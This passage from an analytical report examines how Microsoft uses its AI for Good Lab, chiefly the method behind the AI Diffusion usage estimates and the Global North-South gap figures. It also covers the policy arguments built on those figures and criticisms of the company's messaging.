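Microsoft could make a reasonable case that the Lab influences it in ways that outsiders rarely see. Product teams do not usually publicly list every colleague whose work they used. The Threat Analysis Center's election work with the AI for Good team suggests that at least one operational group found the Lab's skills useful. The Lab's findings also reached senior scientists and the head of the Office of Responsible AI through the media integrity study. Once the Lab has released a model or dataset, a product team can use it without leaving a public trace.

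The case against is that Microsoft often gives credit when research reaches a product. It did so in 2020 for the Azure provenance tool and in 2026 for ASSERT, the testing tool that builds on STAC's research. It has had good opportunities to do the same for the Lab. *Bridging the language gap*, the Lab's page about its language work, covers BYOL and both sets of LINGUA grants but names no product that uses them. The study of human and machine detection likewise gives the detector's accuracy without naming a product.

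The Lab's work has probably not had large, direct effects. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed that the detector, BYOL or anything from the LINGUA grants has reached Copilot, Azure or Bing, and it promotes the Lab so heavily that it would probably announce this. Smaller effects, such as advice to a product team or a borrowed test set, are quite likely but would be hard to detect from outside. The language work has the best chance of producing a larger effect, because Microsoft already sells translation and could add open data from the LINGUA projects without adopting any of the Lab's systems.

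## How Microsoft uses the Lab in public messaging and policy advocacy

In its public messaging, Microsoft uses the Lab's projects as examples of AI doing good. It also uses the Lab's estimates of how many people use AI as evidence in arguments to governments. These estimates have become more prominent since November 2025, when Microsoft launched its first AI Diffusion Report. In the *AI for Good* category of Microsoft's policy blog, six of the twelve posts from that month to September 2026 are about how widely people use AI. Another announces a $19 billion investment in Canada.

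### The Lab's projects as examples

The Lab's 2024 book, *AI for Good*, is the fullest collection of these examples. Lavista Ferres wrote it with William Weeks, Microsoft's director of AI for Health, and its chapters include "Monitoring Whales from Space" and "Social Networks of Giraffes". In Semafor's *A guide to applying AI to real-world problems* (2024), Lavista Ferres said he hoped organisations would find a chapter they could copy, and that people become less afraid of AI once they use it and see the benefit. The book can serve both as a manual for charities and as reassurance for other readers. Microsoft has told similar stories in *The Prompt*, a series with the comedian Trevor Noah, and through grants in Washington State for its 50th anniversary in 2025.

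The examples also appear in posts about policy. In February 2026, Smith and Crampton wrote in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that severe groundwater depletion had led 150,000 farmers in Punjab to adopt water-saving methods of growing rice. The Lab and The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, built a system that uses satellite images to show policymakers where farmers are using these methods. The Lab's contribution was a way to track the change, though a hurried reader could credit it with the change itself.

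### Whether AI is "the only solution"

Some of the Lab's publicity makes the stronger claim that AI is the only solution to a problem. Lavista Ferres came close to this in the Semafor interview. He said that four billion people have no access to a doctor and that "the only solution we have right now" is to make the existing doctors more productive. His example was a phone tool the Lab was working on in Mexico and Colombia for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that affects premature babies. He said that with 200,000 ophthalmologists in the world and millions of premature births, it was physically impossible to diagnose the disease in every baby.

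Those numbers do not show that it is impossible for ophthalmologists to examine every premature baby. If 10 million premature babies a year needed an examination, each ophthalmologist would have to see 50 of them, or about one a week. The difficulty is that babies may need several examinations, few ophthalmologists have the training, and those few tend to work in large cities.

Babies can also be screened without AI. A nurse can photograph the baby's retina and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, as screening programmes in India and the United States have done. This takes a suitable camera and some of the specialist's time. A phone tool could be cheaper and faster, and a hospital with neither a camera nor a specialist to call may otherwise have no screening at all. A baby with severe disease would still need someone to treat it. The tool may well be the best way to reach many of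 these babies, which is a good enough reason to build it. But "only" is too strong, and it discourages people from asking whether the money would do more good spent on cameras and training.

Lavista Ferres told Semafor that no model is perfect and that the aim is to help doctors rather than replace them.

### What the AI Diffusion Reports count

The AI Diffusion Reports estimate what share of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft publishes them through the AI Economy Institute, but the method comes from the Lab. As Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain, it starts with data from Windows computers whose users share diagnostic information with Microsoft. The company can see whether they visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and its own Copilot. The team then scales the result up to the whole population:

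AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

Suppose that 30% of Windows users in a country use AI and 40% of its people have a computer. Then 12% of the population uses AI on a computer. If phones generate one and a half times as much web traffic as computers there, the team assumes that 18% use AI on phones. To avoid double-counting people who do both, the team treats the two habits as independent and subtracts 12% of 18%, or about 2%. The final figure is 28%, and more than half of it is phone use that Microsoft did not observe.

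Misra and colleagues admit that the assumptions behind the phone adjustment are hard to validate. These assumptions matter most in poorer countries, where more people go online only by phone.

The share of people with a computer is partly an assumption too. The team rescales it so that the country with the fewest computers per person counts as 10%, to avoid unrealistically low estimates. If the true share there were 3%, the estimate of AI use on computers would be more than three times too high. Where few users share their data, as in parts of Europe, the team blends the country's figure with the global average. Countries with too little data for their own estimate get a regional one, which is why Ethiopia, Eritrea and Burundi all have the same figure, 6.37%, in the 2025 paper.

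The threshold for "use" is also low. A single visit to one of the tools counts, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out, so a student who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. The team excludes people with less than 90 minutes of computer activity a month, but that activity doesn't have to involve AI.

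Our World in Data helpfully republishes the estimates and explains their limits, but it does not check the numbers. The closest thing to a check comes from the Lab itself. Misra and colleagues found that Google searches for "ChatGPT" were unusually common in several developing countries where their own data also suggested high interest, including Pakistan and Nepal. They also compared their ranking with a World Bank ranking based on visits to ChatGPT's website. The two broadly agreed on Singapore, the United States and Canada, but the World Bank's had very small countries such as Brunei and Suriname at the top, probably because of a few heavy users. These comparisons make the Lab's ranking more believable but provide little evidence about whether its percentages are right. Checking those would take something like a survey of phone users in several poorer countries.

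### Whether the gap is widening

Microsoft published its latest estimates of AI use, for the second quarter of 2026, on 21 September. It estimated that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, up from 17.8% in the first quarter. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 73.3% according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The Chinese report gives 70.1%, but this was also the first-quarter figure, so it is probably out of date.

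Microsoft's main message is that the gap between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South is growing. The table combines the new figures with those in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
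| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has widened, but the ratio has barely moved because use grew at nearly the same rate in both places, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South between the first and last rows. Smith told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that the growth rate in late 2025 was 1.8 per cent in the North but only 1.0 per cent in the South, according to New Kerala's *Microsoft Urges Action to Close Widening AI Divide*. Those numbers are percentage points, and the equivalent growth rates are 7.9% and 7.6%, a much smaller difference.

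Both measures are valid. The gap in percentage points shows how many more people are going without AI, which matters if AI is as useful as Microsoft believes. But when two groups adopt a technology at the same rate from different starting points, that gap grows for a while even if the group that started lower is only a few years behind. The figures so far don't show whether the gap is a delay or a lasting divide.

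### From a usage figure to a policy request

The policy argument comes from the Lab's technical paper. In 15 countries with low internet access, the average AI user share was 9%, compared with 17% for the broader set of 111 countries. Among people with internet access, the share was higher in the 15 countries (23%) than in the others (20%). Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is lack of access, not lack of interest, and that governments and international organisations should prioritise digital infrastructure, affordable internet and digital skills.

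This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The first people online in a poor country are usually richer, better educated and more urban than those still offline, so their enthusiasm may not be typical. Misra and colleagues partly concede this, warning that newly connected users may take up AI more slowly. The estimates for these countries also depend the most on assumptions about phones and computers.

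Microsoft took the argument to governments when it launched the first report. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) offered the report's indices to help policymakers and called for joint action to expand digital infrastructure. Smith and Crampton made a more specific case three months later, in a post published during the India summit. They began with the diffusion report's finding that AI use in the North is "roughly twice" that in the South, rounding up from 1.75 times. They called infrastructure a prerequisite for the spread of AI and wrote that it was difficult to imagine meeting the South's needs without foreign direct investment, including from international technology firms. They also said Microsoft expected its spending on bringing AI to the Global South to reach $50 billion by the end of the decade. In his speech, Smith called for harnessing public capital and for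 demand that would "unleash more capital" for infrastructure.

The Lab's data support the first step of this argument much better than the last. They suggest that fewer people use AI in the Global South and that poor internet access is one reason. They cannot show that foreign companies should build the missing infrastructure, or that a data centre would help more people than cheaper phones. Someone in Zambia can use a chatbot that runs on another continent if the connection is good enough. Smith and Crampton include internet access in their plan, and say that Microsoft and its partners have extended it to 117 million people in Africa. But they also report that the company spent more than $8 billion in its last fiscal year on data centres serving the Global South, compared with about $2 billion on skills, donations and discounts.

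Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells cloud computing from those data centres and AI tools to the people who get connected. That is a reason to check the argument, but it does not make it wrong. The World Bank, which does not sell AI software, also names weak electricity, connectivity and skills as barriers in *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. But it emphasises "small AI", saying that developing countries can gain most from affordable, task-specific systems adapted to local languages and needs. The Lab's flood maps and language models arguably fit that description better than a large data centre does.

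The World Bank is also preparing a Global AI Adoption Index, which could become a useful check on Microsoft's estimates. But the index may not be fully independent, because Microsoft is contributing data from its code-sharing site, GitHub, and its cloud business, Azure.

Crampton, who signed the post, runs the Office of Responsible AI. In July 2026 she also discussed data centres and the digital divide in Euronews' *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). The executive in charge of Microsoft's internal AI rules is therefore also a public advocate for wider use of AI. The two roles are compatible, since people are more likely to adopt AI they trust, but they could conflict when caution would slow adoption.

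Microsoft adapts the figures to other audiences. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes a race between the United States and China to promote their own models, and points to the growing use of the Chinese model DeepSeek in Africa. For Swiss readers, Microsoft (2026) led with the news that Switzerland remained above average. For Americans, Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reported that 32.9% of working-age people in metropolitan counties used AI, against 16.2% in rural ones. Lavista Ferres told Lichtenberg (2026), in *America’s new AI map shows something surprising*, that a large gap remained after controlling for factors such as age and income. When asked about Texas's high use and growing population, he cautioned that the data could show only correlation for now.

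Microsoft had also argued from its own usage data in 2019, when it used records of download speeds to argue that official maps greatly overstated broadband access in the United States, and it pressed for better maps. That argument had a similar weakness, because a household may have broadband available and choose not to pay for it. Its strength was also similar, since Microsoft could see what people actually did, while the official data showed only what companies said they offered.

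### Criticisms and Microsoft's replies

The criticism that most directly concerns the Lab is that a company selling AI is measuring how much AI the world needs. Smith answered a version of it in Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026), arguing that closing the gap in the United States matters to more than technology companies looking for customers because AI could, for example, help a shrinking number of rural doctors see more patients. He also conceded that the products are part of the problem and have to become more useful and easier to use. Microsoft acknowledges that its metric is imperfect, promises to add other indicators and publishes the resulting dataset. This is a fairly good answer because outsiders can examine the method and its assumptions, but they cannot rerun the calculation without the underlying Windows data, which only Microsoft has.

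Low AI use can also reflect people's choices, which the word "gap" obscures. Some non-users have tried AI and found no use for it, or don't trust it. Axios reports that most urban respondents expected AI to serve the public interest, but fewer than 40% of rural respondents did. Better internet access would do little to change the minds of people who are already online and doubt AI.

Other criticisms concern the company as a whole. Microsoft announced Elevate, its $4 billion education and charity programme, in July 2025, a week after a round of layoffs. The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B* reported the pledge alongside the billions that Microsoft hopes to earn from AI and the 15,000 jobs it had cut in two months. Smith replied that efficiency gains from AI were "not a predominant factor" in the cuts. But he acknowledged to GeekWire that rising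 capital spending, an estimated $80 billion that year, had put pressure on operating costs, which in technology are largely staff costs. By his account, then, spending on AI contributed more to the layoffs than AI replacing workers did. Asked what he would say to people who had lost their jobs, he defended the pledge as an investment in the future and added that it did not mean anyone should feel better. The Lab had no evident part in the layoffs.

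In April 2025, employees protesting against Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military used the phrase "AI for good" to criticise the company. Their complaint concerned what Microsoft sells rather than the Lab's projects. The next month, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its AI and cloud services had been used to harm people in Gaza. In September it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

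Reporters have also contrasted the company's environmental messages with its sales of AI to oil and gas producers. Microsoft's 2022 principles respond that it gives specialised engineering help with extraction only to energy companies that have committed to net zero emissions by 2050. This criticism is more relevant to the Lab than the protest is, because Microsoft presents the Lab's wildlife and climate projects as part of its environmental record. Even when those projects succeed, their results don't show the public how much oil Microsoft's other customers extract with its help.
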